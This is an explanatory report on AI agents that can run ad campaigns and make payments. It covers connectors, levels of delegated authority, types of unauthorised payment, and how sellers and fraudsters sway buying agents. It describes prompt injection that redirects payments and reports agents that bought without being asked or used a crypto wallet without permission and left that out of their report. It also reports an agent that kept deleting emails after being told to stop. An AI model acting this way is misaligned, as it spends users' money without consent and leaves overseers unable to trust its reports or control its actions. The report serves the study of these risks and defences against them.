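# AI agents with access to advertising and payment systems: fraud and manipulation risks for businesses and consumers

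## How AI agents get access to ad accounts and payment methods

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through software tools. An agent with access to an advertiser's account can put a headline into an advert, launch the campaign, check the number of clicks the next morning and raise the budget, whereas a chatbot can only suggest the headline. Between October 2025 and August 2026, most of the large advertising platforms opened official ways for agents to work inside their customers' accounts. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched a wallet that lets agents buy things with their users' payment cards. An agent commits the money and reputation of its user, the person or business it acts for.

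### Connectors

An agent reaches an outside account through a connector, an interface that lets it read or change the account. Most advertising connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Luis Rijo (2026) calculates in *Explaining MCP* that, without a shared protocol, programmers would have to build 144 separate links to join a dozen AI applications to a dozen data sources, each link with its own login and error handling. With one, each of the 24 parties does the work once. By December 2025, when Anthropic gave the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation, the company counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, the programs on the account's side of the connection.

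An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools. Each tool is a function, such as fetching a report or creating a campaign, with a formal description of the inputs it needs. Google's developer guide gives the example of a user asking how a campaign is doing this week. The model picks the tool that searches the account, and the server runs the search. The results are added to the model's context window, which is the text the model is working from, and the model turns them into a readable answer. Changes to the account work the same way but use a different tool. When Amazon tested its connector in a closed beta in late 2025, a user could raise a campaign's budget to $500 with a single sentence, according to PPC Land's *Amazon launches closed beta for AI agent advertising integration*.

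An agent is vulnerable when results come back, because the model receives both its user's request and the material it fetches as text, and may treat a sentence on a web page as if the user had typed it. Prompt injection means placing text in such material so that the agent takes it for an instruction. Snap's *Ads MCP*, a guide for Snapchat advertisers, warns that an agent can use whatever access it holds, even when the instruction came from a document or web page and not from the advertiser.

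### How a user grants access

Users normally connect an agent by signing in on the platform's own page and approving a consent screen, without handing over their password. The platform then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software sends with each request. On Snap, an administrator must first admit the particular agent to the organisation, and each member must then authorise their own access. Members can withdraw that access later, which takes effect within a few minutes but cuts off every agent they have connected. On X (formerly Twitter), a token expires after about two hours. The software can renew it without asking again if the user agreed to this at the start, and X advises users always to agree.

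A token gives the agent access only to the accounts that the token's owner could already open. This restricts the agent considerably at an agency where a junior buyer handles three clients, but hardly at all at a small shop, where the owner is usually the administrator of every account.

The more important limit is whether the agent can change what it sees. With read access, an agent can leak business data or give bad advice. Write access lets it change the account, for example by launching an advert or raising a budget, so a mistaken or manipulated agent can spend money directly. Platforms handle these permissions differently. X has separate read and write permissions, and every attempted change fails if the user doesn't grant write permission. In its *Ads and Commerce* documentation, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tells developers to request the permissions to read and manage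 ads in a single list. Meta separately offers rules that a business can use to let an agent see performance data but not change budgets, as Levitan and Patel explain in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (2026).

Google's connector for Google Ads requires one general Google Ads permission. For its first year, the connector was read-only because it had no tools for making changes. On 2 November 2026 Google released a version with four tools that create ad material, upload videos and manage labels, and switched them on by default. A week later, Google's guide still described the connector as read-only, as Rijo reported in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* (2026). None of the four tools can raise a budget, but a routine update could leave a business that had approved a reporting tool with one that can also change its account. A limit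 that the platform attaches to the access token is more reliable, because a new version of the connector cannot loosen it.

What an agent can technically reach is also different from what its user has agreed to. Delegated authority is what a user has allowed an agent to do in advance, with its limits. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on agents that trade and pay, distinguish four levels:

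- At level 0 the agent advises and people act.
- At level 1 the agent carries out types of transaction that a person has approved beforehand, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.
- At level 2 it handles a broad range of transactions under a general policy, and people review the results from time to time.
- At level 3 people set the goals and constraints, and nobody looks at single transactions.

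Mao and colleagues use the term "autonomous financial agent" only for software that pays without a person approving each transaction. They call a system that waits for confirmation every time a "co-pilot".

### How money moves in advertising and in card payments

Advertisers buy a large share of online adverts by auction. When someone opens a page or scrolls through a feed, the platform takes a fraction of a second to compare the advertisers who want to reach that person. Each advertiser has set a budget, often per day, and either sets a bid or lets the platform do the bidding. The platform typically chooses which advert to show based on the bid and an estimate of how likely the person is to respond. What the advertiser pays for depends on the campaign's goal. On X, advertisers pay per link click if they want website visits and per thousand views if they want to reach many people, while others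 pay per new follower or app installation.

The advertiser stores a card with the platform or arranges a credit line, and the platform collects as charges build up, without a checkout page. X does not let software add a new source of funds through its advertising interface, so an agent there can spend only from an existing source. Even with that limit, an agent can overspend. If it raises a daily budget from $50 to $500 on a Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday evening, the bill for those three days can reach about $1,500 instead of the $150 the owner expected. To the owner's bank, it looks like an ordinary charge from a familiar merchant.

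A card payment in an online shop involves a buyer, a merchant, their banks, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The buyer enters the card details. The merchant's bank, usually with the help of a payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal, sends a request over the network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks the available funds or credit, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment within seconds. It later pays the merchant's bank, with fees deducted along the way, and the purchase appears on the buyer's account or monthly bill.

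A card payment can be reversed through a chargeback. The cardholder disputes the payment with the issuing bank, which reclaims the money from the merchant's bank under the card network's rules, and the merchant's bank takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence such as proof of delivery. A push payment is a bank transfer that the payer's bank sends on the payer's instruction. The money may arrive within seconds, and the payer has no comparable claim under a card network's rules, so recovery depends on how quickly the banks act and on national law. Cryptocurrency payments are usually even harder to reverse.

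### What access exists in late 2026

Advertising platforms differ in how much they let AI agents do. TikTok's head of product marketing promised that customers' AI systems could "plan, launch and optimize campaigns without manual intervention", according to Digiday's *TikTok launches MCP server to let AI agents run campaigns*. Snap's system, which MediaPost covered in early August in *Snap Launches 'Human-First' AI-Powered MCP For Advertisers* (2026), only gives advice. Ten of X's first 23 tools could change live accounts, according to Rijo's *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* (2026), and X now lists 74 tools.

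Advertisers can choose from many AI assistants. Amazon accepts custom-built agents as well as Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini (Despins, *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server*, 2026). Meta began with Claude and ChatGPT (PPC Land, *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT*, 2026) and within three months opened access to any developer with a registered Meta app. TikTok (2026) lists Claude, Perplexity, Kimi and Manus, among others. Microsoft supports ChatGPT and Claude as well as its own Copilot (Microsoft Advertising, *AI Max for Search and other product news for August 2026*, 2026). Of the eight platforms compared in *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026), only Pinterest had announced a connector without releasing it to the public.

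| Platform | Official connector opened | Access in late 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 7 October 2025 | Reading; a few kinds of change since 2 November 2026 | Rijo |
| Amazon | Closed beta 13 November 2025, open beta 2 February 2026 | Reading and writing | Rijo; Despins |
| Meta | 29 April 2026; any developer from 16 July | Reading and writing | PPC Land; Levitan and Patel |
| TikTok | Mid-May 2026 | Reading and writing | Rijo; TikTok |
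| Microsoft | Open pilot 17 June 2026 | Reading | Rijo; Microsoft Advertising |
| Snap | Early August 2026 | Reading; writing planned | MediaPost; Snap |
| X | Late August 2026 | Reading and writing | Rijo; X |
| Pinterest | Not public in November 2026 | None yet | Bhavin M. |

Access to consumers' cards has developed less smoothly. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025, soon moved away from it, and by March 2026 had turned to helping people find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). On 13 November 2026 it returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and offered first to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises that agents never have access to the actual card details, that every purchase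 requires a security check, and that buyers keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes. The user also has to authorise each purchase, which makes an agent with this wallet a co-pilot by the definition that Mao and colleagues use.

Agents that pay without a user approving each purchase are more common in cryptocurrency and software services. Under x402, a protocol started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a website can respond to a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain for payments, wrote the Machine Payments Protocol for similar charges. Mao and colleagues judged it the most operationally mature of the protocols they examined in early 2026. At that time, they found no widely adopted implementation of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed records to show what a user has authorised.

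Figures for the volume of buying by agents are scarce. One comes from the group that proposed a technical standard for agent commerce in March 2026, which reported more than $3 million in transactions between agents on Virtuals, a cryptocurrency platform. Mao and colleagues, who cite the figure, note that it is unaudited. It is about what one modest online retailer might turn over in a year, and it does not cover consumer purchases. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but very few of them could use the wallet at launch. TikTok reported by the end of June that the number of advertisers running campaigns through its connector had grown by over 200 per cent since launch, but did not give the starting number. Access to ad accounts is already broad. For consumer purchases by agents, the evidence so far shows that products are available, but not that people spend much through them.

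### One small business, from connection to chargeback

Take a two-person firm that sells table lamps online. The owner connects an agent to the firm's ad account, its shop software and its payment processor, grants write access to all three, and asks the agent to sell more lamps before the holidays. The connection itself commits the firm to nothing. Money or a promise leaves the owner's hands at these later points:

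1. The agent publishes a product page. The price, the delivery date and the words "suitable for bathrooms" are now promises to anyone who orders. If the agent also adds the lamp to a Meta product catalogue, one of the functions in Meta's *Ads MCP Server* documentation, the same claims can travel into adverts.
2. The agent starts a campaign, and from then on each click adds to what the firm owes the platform. On X a new campaign begins in a paused state and needs a second command to start, but the agent has a tool for that command too.
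3. Sales look good, so the agent raises the daily budget. The stored card covers it.
4. A customer complains about a late parcel. The agent offers 20 per cent off the next order, in a private message that the owner may never read.
5. The agent orders more stock. If it pays the supplier by card and nothing arrives, the firm may be able to dispute the charge. If it sends a bank transfer to the account number on a forged invoice, the money is probably gone.
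6. The agent issues a refund through the payment processor. The firm has no chargeback against its own customer, so a refund to the wrong person is hard to get back.
7. Weeks later, buyers whose lamps rusted in the bathroom go to their banks, and the resulting chargebacks take money out of the firm's account without any further action by the agent or the owner.

Only the stock order looks like a purchase. A spending limit on the firm's card would catch an oversized order and perhaps an oversized advertising bill, but not problems with the product page, the discount or the refund.

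Harm can arise in four ways, which call for different remedies. The agent may make a mistake despite honest instructions and information, for example by misreading a sales report and multiplying the budget. Someone may deceive the agent with a forged invoice, or with text on a supplier's website that the agent mistakes for an order from its user. The agent may deceive customers, for example by inventing reviews because its task was to sell more lamps. Or the user may be a fraudster with no lamps to sell, in which case the agent is doing what its user wants when it builds the shop, buys the adverts and fends off complaints. A spending limit or an approval screen can protect an honest user from the agent's mistakes and from people who try to trick it, but it doesn't protect a fraudster's victims, because the fraudster sets the limit and gives the approval.

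## When a payment or ad purchase by an agent counts as authorised

When people shop by hand, one click on "pay" settles several matters at once. The buyer has the card, may use it, has picked the goods and has seen the price. The payments industry has always treated that click as the signal of intent, as one interviewee told TechRound, and an agent that buys on its own takes the click away. Four things that used to coincide can then come apart:

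- Access is the technical means to pay, such as a saved card, a login or a token.
- Permission is what the user has allowed the agent to spend, on what, and up to what limit.
- The instruction is what the user asked for on this occasion.
- Endorsement is whether the user would have made the purchase, knowing all the facts.

A payment is authorised if it falls within the permission the user gave, whether in advance or when the agent asked. Giving an agent access to an account does not by itself authorise every payment the agent can make. Nor does authorisation depend on the user endorsing the purchase, because every regretted purchase would then be unauthorised and no shop could rely on an order. Banks have difficulty applying this test because they can usually see only that the agent had access, not what the user permitted. In PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an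 Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of FIS, which supplies technology to banks, says the next questions are who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it.

The wording of an instruction often shows whether an agent may make a purchase, as in "buy me these shoes" versus "find me these shoes". But few people spell out the limits, so the agent has to infer them, and it cannot assume permission just because an item suits the user's taste. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked fifteen people to imagine being a shopper and choose the most an agent should do without checking back: not buy, ask first, or buy. Even when the item suited the shopper, could be returned, had a normal price and came with full information, 37 of 63 answers did not allow an automatic purchase. Agreement among the fifteen was also low, at about 0.25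 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so an agent cannot infer one user's permission from what most people would allow.

### Unauthorised, mistaken and induced payments

A payment is unauthorised when no permission covers it. The classic case is a payment made with stolen access. *Martinez man says his AI was hacked as fraudulent charges racked up* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a man in Martinez, California, found charges in euros on his bank account and linked them to his Claude account. He told reporters he had not authorised them, while Anthropic denied that the Claude app was the cause. An agent with legitimate access can also make an unauthorised payment if its user never allowed it to spend.

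A payment is mistaken when the agent misreads the instruction or the facts, and induced when someone else misleads the agent. That someone may be a criminal using a fake shop or an injected instruction, or an ordinary retailer who "sneaks" a paid service into the cart, a practice that *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) lists among manipulative designs. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) tested the effect of pre-ticked extras on 17 models that anyone can download. The agents were told not to buy extras the user had not requested. In bookings where the user did not want the extra, they bought it 11.3 per cent of the time when the booking page had ticked it in advance, and never when it had not.

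"Unauthorised" describes whether a payment was permitted, while "mistaken" and "induced" describe how it came about, so one payment can be both unauthorised and induced. The distinction matters for prevention because identity checks can catch a thief who uses someone else's login, but not the right agent when it pays with the right credentials for a bad reason. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, covers twenty kinds of abuse, six of which involve the right agent and credentials.

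### Five cases

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to €100 on a purchase without asking, and tells it to buy a particular pair of running shoes in size 42. The agent orders size 24 by mistake. The payment is still authorised, because the user allowed the agent to buy shoes at that price. The user can probably fix the mistake by returning the shoes.

Suppose the agent now finds the shoes for €80, with 20 per cent off for anyone who joins a membership at €9.99 a month. It joins and saves €16, but after the second monthly fee the user has lost money. Permission to buy shoes does not cover an open-ended promise to pay, so at least the renewals are unauthorised, even though the first bill was lower than the user expected. Agents do not reliably make this distinction. Liu also told agents to cancel subscriptions on pages that offered a discount or a pause instead. When the user had ruled out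 such offers beforehand, none of 1,343 attempts ended with the agent accepting one. Without that instruction, 168 did, nearly all of them from three of the 17 models, which did not treat an instruction to cancel as a refusal of a cheaper plan.

In another case, the agent splits a €180 purchase into two €90 orders, each under the limit. Together the orders are unauthorised, because the user set the limit in order to hear about large spending. Manifund's *Delegated AI payment safety benchmark*, a proposal for a set of test scenarios, includes purchases split in this way and $1 trials that turn into subscriptions. In tests by Shimizu and colleagues, sixteen models almost always respected a plain price ceiling, buying an item priced 20 per cent above the shopper's stated maximum in 0.4 per cent of cases. But each test involved a single item at a single price, so the models had no opportunity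 to split a purchase. A daily or monthly limit partly addresses splitting. For people who approve purchases one at a time, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a screen that links each request to earlier steps and shows their combined effect.

If the agent buys the right shoes in the right size from a shop that does not exist, it has followed the instruction and kept to the limit. The payment lacks only endorsement, because the user would never have agreed to pay a thief. This is an induced payment, the hardest of the five types to classify. One could argue that permission to buy shoes never covered paying a fake shop, or that the user let the agent choose the shop and so accepted the risk of a bad choice. The choice between these readings is a legal one, since the agent's conduct is the same under both.

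In the last case, a shop owner asks an advertising agent for fifty orders a week and sets no spending cap, and the agent triples the daily budget to get them. CPA Practice Advisor's *The Biggest Risk in Agentic Commerce Is Unauthorized Autonomous Spend* calls spending "unauthorized" when it happens because an agent's authority was too broad. That seems the wrong word, because the owner allowed the spending by leaving the amount open. The payment is authorised but unwelcome, and the remedy is a cap. If the owner had set a cap and the agent had raised it, the extra spending would be unauthorised.

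### Do agents buy without being asked?

In an early experiment on this question, *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) rebuilt the website of the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, an Austrian daily, with working adverts, logins and paywalls. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each attempted ten tasks on the site through an open-source browser tool, ten times per task, for a total of 300 runs. In early trials the models had refused steps that needed payment data, so the researchers added an invented email address, password and card number to the relevant prompts. They did this so that a refusal would reflect unwillingness rather than missing data.

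Two tasks tested whether a model would buy a subscription without being asked. The user wanted a report on a site's sports articles, and the most suitable article was behind a paywall. No model subscribed; they either gave only the headline or used free articles instead.

Another task told the agents to look for sweepstakes and sign up. The site carried an advert for 20 per cent off digital subscriptions with a chance to win a trip for two, and entering required a subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet subscribed in all ten runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in seven. In the other three, Gemini did not recognise the advert as a sweepstake, so no model declined to enter after seeing that entry cost money. Across the tasks that left the choice of plan open, Claude chose the cheapest plan in 24 of 30 subscriptions, while Gemini chose the most expensive digital plan in 20 of 27.

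Nitu and colleagues conclude that the agents pay when the goal depends on it and otherwise look for a free route. The "100 per cent" result is less damning than it sounds, because a user who supplies a card number for use "if you need it" has given access and perhaps some permission. The agents inferred the rest of the permission from the goal and did not override a refusal. Still, hardly anyone would approve buying a newspaper subscription to get a raffle ticket, and a human assistant would have mentioned it first.

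All three models are long out of date, but newer models are not necessarily more cautious. The sixteen models that Shimizu and colleagues tested in 2026 bought in 39 to 87 per cent of the cases where a person had not authorised an automatic purchase. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, did so in 55 per cent, and the much later GPT-5.5 in 51 per cent. In 60 per cent of the purchases based on weak product information, the model had itself marked the information as missing or contradictory. However, the researchers used a prompt that strongly encouraged buying. They told the agent that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want interruptions, and that stopping at a recommendation left the task unfinished. When the prompt was worded cautiously, nearly every model refrained from buying if the evidence was weak. When the researchers gave each model a short list of one person's rules,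 the share of unauthorised purchases fell to between 11 and 48 per cent.

The strongest current models have become good at a related skill, spotting charges they should not pay. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks. Across all 12 models, however, agents paid 52 of the 108 times a seller billed them again for data they already had. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the repeat charges it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. The sums were fractions of a cent, and BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, runs the gateway through which it tested the models. The tasks also assumed that the client wanted purchases made, so an agent could pass them all and still buy something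 for a user who only wanted a price.

### Documented cases

This happened to a Washington Post journalist in early 2025. He asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that works in its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to grocery services where he had stored his cards. Minutes later he got a purchase notification on his phone. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19 and added delivery, service, priority and bag fees and a tip, for a total of $31.43, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). The journalist had given Operator the access it needed to buy eggs, but had only asked it to find them. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, and acknowledged that the agent had failed to do so. In the experiment by Nitu and colleagues a few months later, Operator did pause for confirmation at purchases.

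On 26 June 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. When it could not get free ones, it used a funded wallet it was not authorised to use, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), which drew on the company's own disclosure. The tokens had little real value, so "robbed" is a strong word for the damage. The agent also left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026). This is more troubling, because a user who relies on such reports would not have known there was anything to dispute.

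A third case involves a larger sum, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from an AI agent, which is an unreliable source. In Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, a reporter questions a publicity agent from a Manchester student's project. According to its replies, another agent lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

These three cases show that unrequested spending happens outside the laboratory, but they are too few to estimate its rate. In the two better-documented cases, the agent was pursuing its user's goal and nobody had tricked it.

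### Approval before each purchase

The obvious remedy is to have the agent fill the cart and a person confirm the purchase. Confirmation supplies the missing permission and lets the user reject a purchase they don't endorse. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet works this way, and most people seem to want it. In an Accenture survey of 25,590 people, cited by Shimizu and colleagues, 74 per cent would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

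The request for approval has to come from software that blocks the payment until the user answers, because a model can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting emails from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Checking afterwards is too late if the payment can't be reversed, yet *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents at the time ran a task to the end and let the user inspect only the result.

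Asking users for confirmation takes up their attention. In Liu's tests, a simple rule-based program that asked before every step made no errors, but it asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per booking. Another program also made no errors and asked only the questions it needed, so avoiding errors need not mean asking unnecessary questions. The language models asked only 6 to 82 per cent of the questions they should have asked. Shimizu and colleagues tried a compromise in which a second, cheaper model checks whether the product information answers the shopper's concern and requests confirmation only if it does not. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence and made 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. However, the test cases made gaps in the product information unusually easy to see, and the check ignores price and return terms.

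The larger doubt is whether people use the chance to refuse. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. They spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40 per cent of the excess actions. About a third approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass. For a second group, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven excess ones to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. A third group wrote rules in advance but mostly chose "ask", so they still had to decide during the task, and they approved 67 per cent of the excess actions they saw.

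No real money was at stake, and some participants may have liked the idea of insurance, in which case their approval was genuine permission. Liking the offer better explains why people accepted the lounge pass than why 35 per cent of the first group approved the request to read private messages. The on-screen descriptions used plain language and gave the amounts, so poor wording does not explain the approvals.

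The most common approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Among 290 reports of agents mishandling files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 80 to settings that approve everything automatically, which users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. A business whose agent adjusts adverts and orders stock all day may tire of prompts in the same way, though someone who buys shoes twice a year will not. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents sometimes looked for another route after a user refused an action, and the tools gave users no clear way to say whether they were rejecting only that action or any way of achieving the same result.

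A user can also approve a purchase based on wrong information. Operator reported the price of the eggs as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. If it had asked for approval first and shown that figure, its user might have agreed to a price about $12 below what he paid. An approval prompt would avoid that error if it took the total, the seller's name and any renewal terms from the checkout instead of the agent's summary. It would not expose a fake shop, because the fraudster writes the checkout page.

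## How sellers and fraudsters manipulate agents that buy

A buying agent gets nearly everything it knows about a product from people who want to sell it. They write the product page, pay for a place in the results and, if they are dishonest, write the reviews as well. Manipulating a buying agent means using this influence to change what it picks without making the offer any better for its user. The main forms, from lawful to criminal, are:

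- A shop places a product at the top of the page, or a seller rewords a description to suit the models that will read it. Both are ordinary marketing.
- A seller pays for placement. EU and US rules allow this if buyers can recognise the advert as an advert.
- A seller invents reviews, awards or certificates, which consumer law in the EU and the US prohibits.
- A fraudster sets up a fake shop that takes the money and sends a counterfeit or nothing at all.
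- An attacker uses prompt injection, so that the agent treats text on a page as an order, for example to send a payment elsewhere.

### Why a model confuses information with instructions

Prompt injection is possible because the user's request and a fetched web page both reach the model as text. Software marks where each one begins, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over a web page. But models learn this priority only from examples, so unusual wording can defeat it. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by passing data, such as a customer's name, in a separate slot that the database never runs as a command, but language models have no such slot.

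A shopping agent cannot ignore every instruction on a page, because it has to follow some of them, such as "Choose a size before adding to basket", to complete a purchase. The agent has to judge which instructions serve its user. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (Guo, Tang and Huang, 2025) describes telling legitimate instructions from malicious input as a fundamental challenge for language models.

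Once an injection succeeds, the payment system may not stop the resulting payment. Mao and colleagues looked for attacks in which a failure in one part of an agent's system causes harm in another part and bypasses that part's defences. In one example, injected text misleads the model into ordering a transfer that nobody authorised. The wallet carries out the order because it comes from the right agent with the right credentials.

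Sellers can manipulate an agent through ordinary persuasion, without prompt injection. If a restaurant falsely claims 50,000 satisfied customers, a filter that removes every instruction from the page will leave the claim in place because it contains no instruction. A good agent should take popularity into account, and it goes wrong here only because the claim is false and hard to check.

Models also respond to some of the same appeals as people. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, cites an experiment with 126,000 conversations and three leading models. Prompts based on seven classic principles of persuasion raised the share of requests the models at least partly complied with from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. Because the appeals were in the prompts rather than on a shop's page, the experiment does not measure how much more the models would buy.

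### Position, badges and wording

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how lawful influence affects purchases. They built a mock shop that showed eight real Amazon products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent saw a screenshot of the page and had to pick something suitable for a typical person. For each of eight product types, the researchers generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Because these changes were random, the experiment shows what caused the agents' choices.

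The researchers summarised the agent's choices by giving each product a score, U. The probability that the agent picks a product is e^U for that product divided by the sum of e^U for all eight products. Each product feature raises or lowers the score. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.060, while price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. A seller who gains the badge could therefore raise the price by about 92 per cent (a factor of e^(1.060/1.623)) and sell as much as before.

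The same calculation for other features gives these price increases, as reported by Allouah and colleagues:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | about a third | 67% | about a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

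The researchers in this experiment assigned the badges at random, so they carried no information about the products. For a product with a 10 per cent chance of being selected, a badge raised that chance to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model. The agents could not know the badges were random, and trusting a shop's endorsement is reasonable if the shop awards it honestly. But this trust lets a shop steer agents towards whatever it wants to sell.

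Agents also favour products in certain positions on the page, which is harder to defend as a reason to buy. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right-hand side. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. They still preferred certain positions when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, so the preference did not come from how the models read images. *A Cue's Hidden Price* likewise found that AI shoppers prefer options that appear early.

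Allouah and colleagues tested wording by giving a second model the page and the sales figures and asking it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points. A seller who tunes pages in this way may have to start again when the model changes. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from products in the bottom row to those in the top row.

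These biases affect an agent's choices most when the user gives few instructions. When the researchers specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models they tested almost always complied. Asking the models to prioritise price also reduced the badge's influence, though position still had some effect. An agent told to buy "the cheapest one with at least four stars" is therefore harder for a seller to manipulate than one told to buy "a good one".

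### The advantage of answering first

Some sellers will use their own agents to answer questions and make offers by message. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated such a market. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked about prices and services, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses.

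The researchers measured each customer's gain as V × F − P. V is the value of getting everything the customer asked for, set at twice the average price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. A cheap restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted therefore produces a loss.

Making the first offer mattered more than anything else a business did. Every model favoured the first offer it received and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. GPT-4.1, which showed the weakest preference, chose the first contractor's offer in 60 per cent of cases and the third in 13.3 per cent. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time.

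By contrast, the order of the search results hardly affected GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash in the simulated market. The findings from the mock shop may have differed because the agent there bought straight from the page, while agents in the simulated market used the list only to find out whom to contact.

Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but a business can lawfully exploit the habit by spending money on faster replies instead of better food or lower prices. A marketplace could remove much of this advantage without changing the model, by collecting offers for a few minutes and showing them to the agent together.

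### Adverts inside tool results

In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" label reduced a 10 per cent chance of selection to between 7.9 and 8.9 per cent. Adverts can still influence agents, because advertisers usually pay for a better position too. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label lowered a product's score by 0.135, while being in the top row raised it by 1.224.

An agent's resistance to adverts also depends on whom it works for. In a Princeton and University of Washington study of flight booking, 15 of 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored option in over half of cases, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026). That study looked at conflicts between the user's interests and the platform's, which the agents in the mock shop did not face. A shopper using a booking site's assistant can expect less protection than one using an independent agent.

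Adverts can also reach an agent through the tools it uses. Suppose a user asks for a tent, and the agent calls a product-search tool on an outside MCP server. The server returns ten listings, including one that a manufacturer paid to have included, and the model uses them to write its answer. The user learns that the listing is an advert only if the server labelled it and the model repeats the label.

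In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured how many servers that provide tools to AI agents carry advertising. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded and listed their tools. They found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57 per cent, and 226 returned adverts in response to test queries. On about half of those 226, the operators had inserted the adverts themselves. The researchers also identified 173 advertising networks that sell space in tool results or AI answers, 107 of them only in chat apps and agent programs. Only ten of the servers mentioned any of these networks in their descriptions.

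Of the 6,499 adverts the researchers examined, only 9.3 per cent had an explicit sponsored label and 30 per cent named the advertiser. The researchers checked for five kinds of disclosure drawn from EU and US rules, and 42.2 per cent of the adverts had none. Almost two-thirds of the links hid where they led, usually behind a redirect on the operator's own site. When a query suggested the user wanted to buy something, the servers returned different adverts but did not label them any better.

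Most of these adverts were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys. The operator may attach such a link to a result that the server would have returned anyway, so the advert may not have changed the recommendation. Pouryousef and colleagues attributed 2,954 adverts to affiliate links and only 197 to sponsored placement by operators. They could not examine another 159,724 addresses that required a login, so the true number is probably higher.

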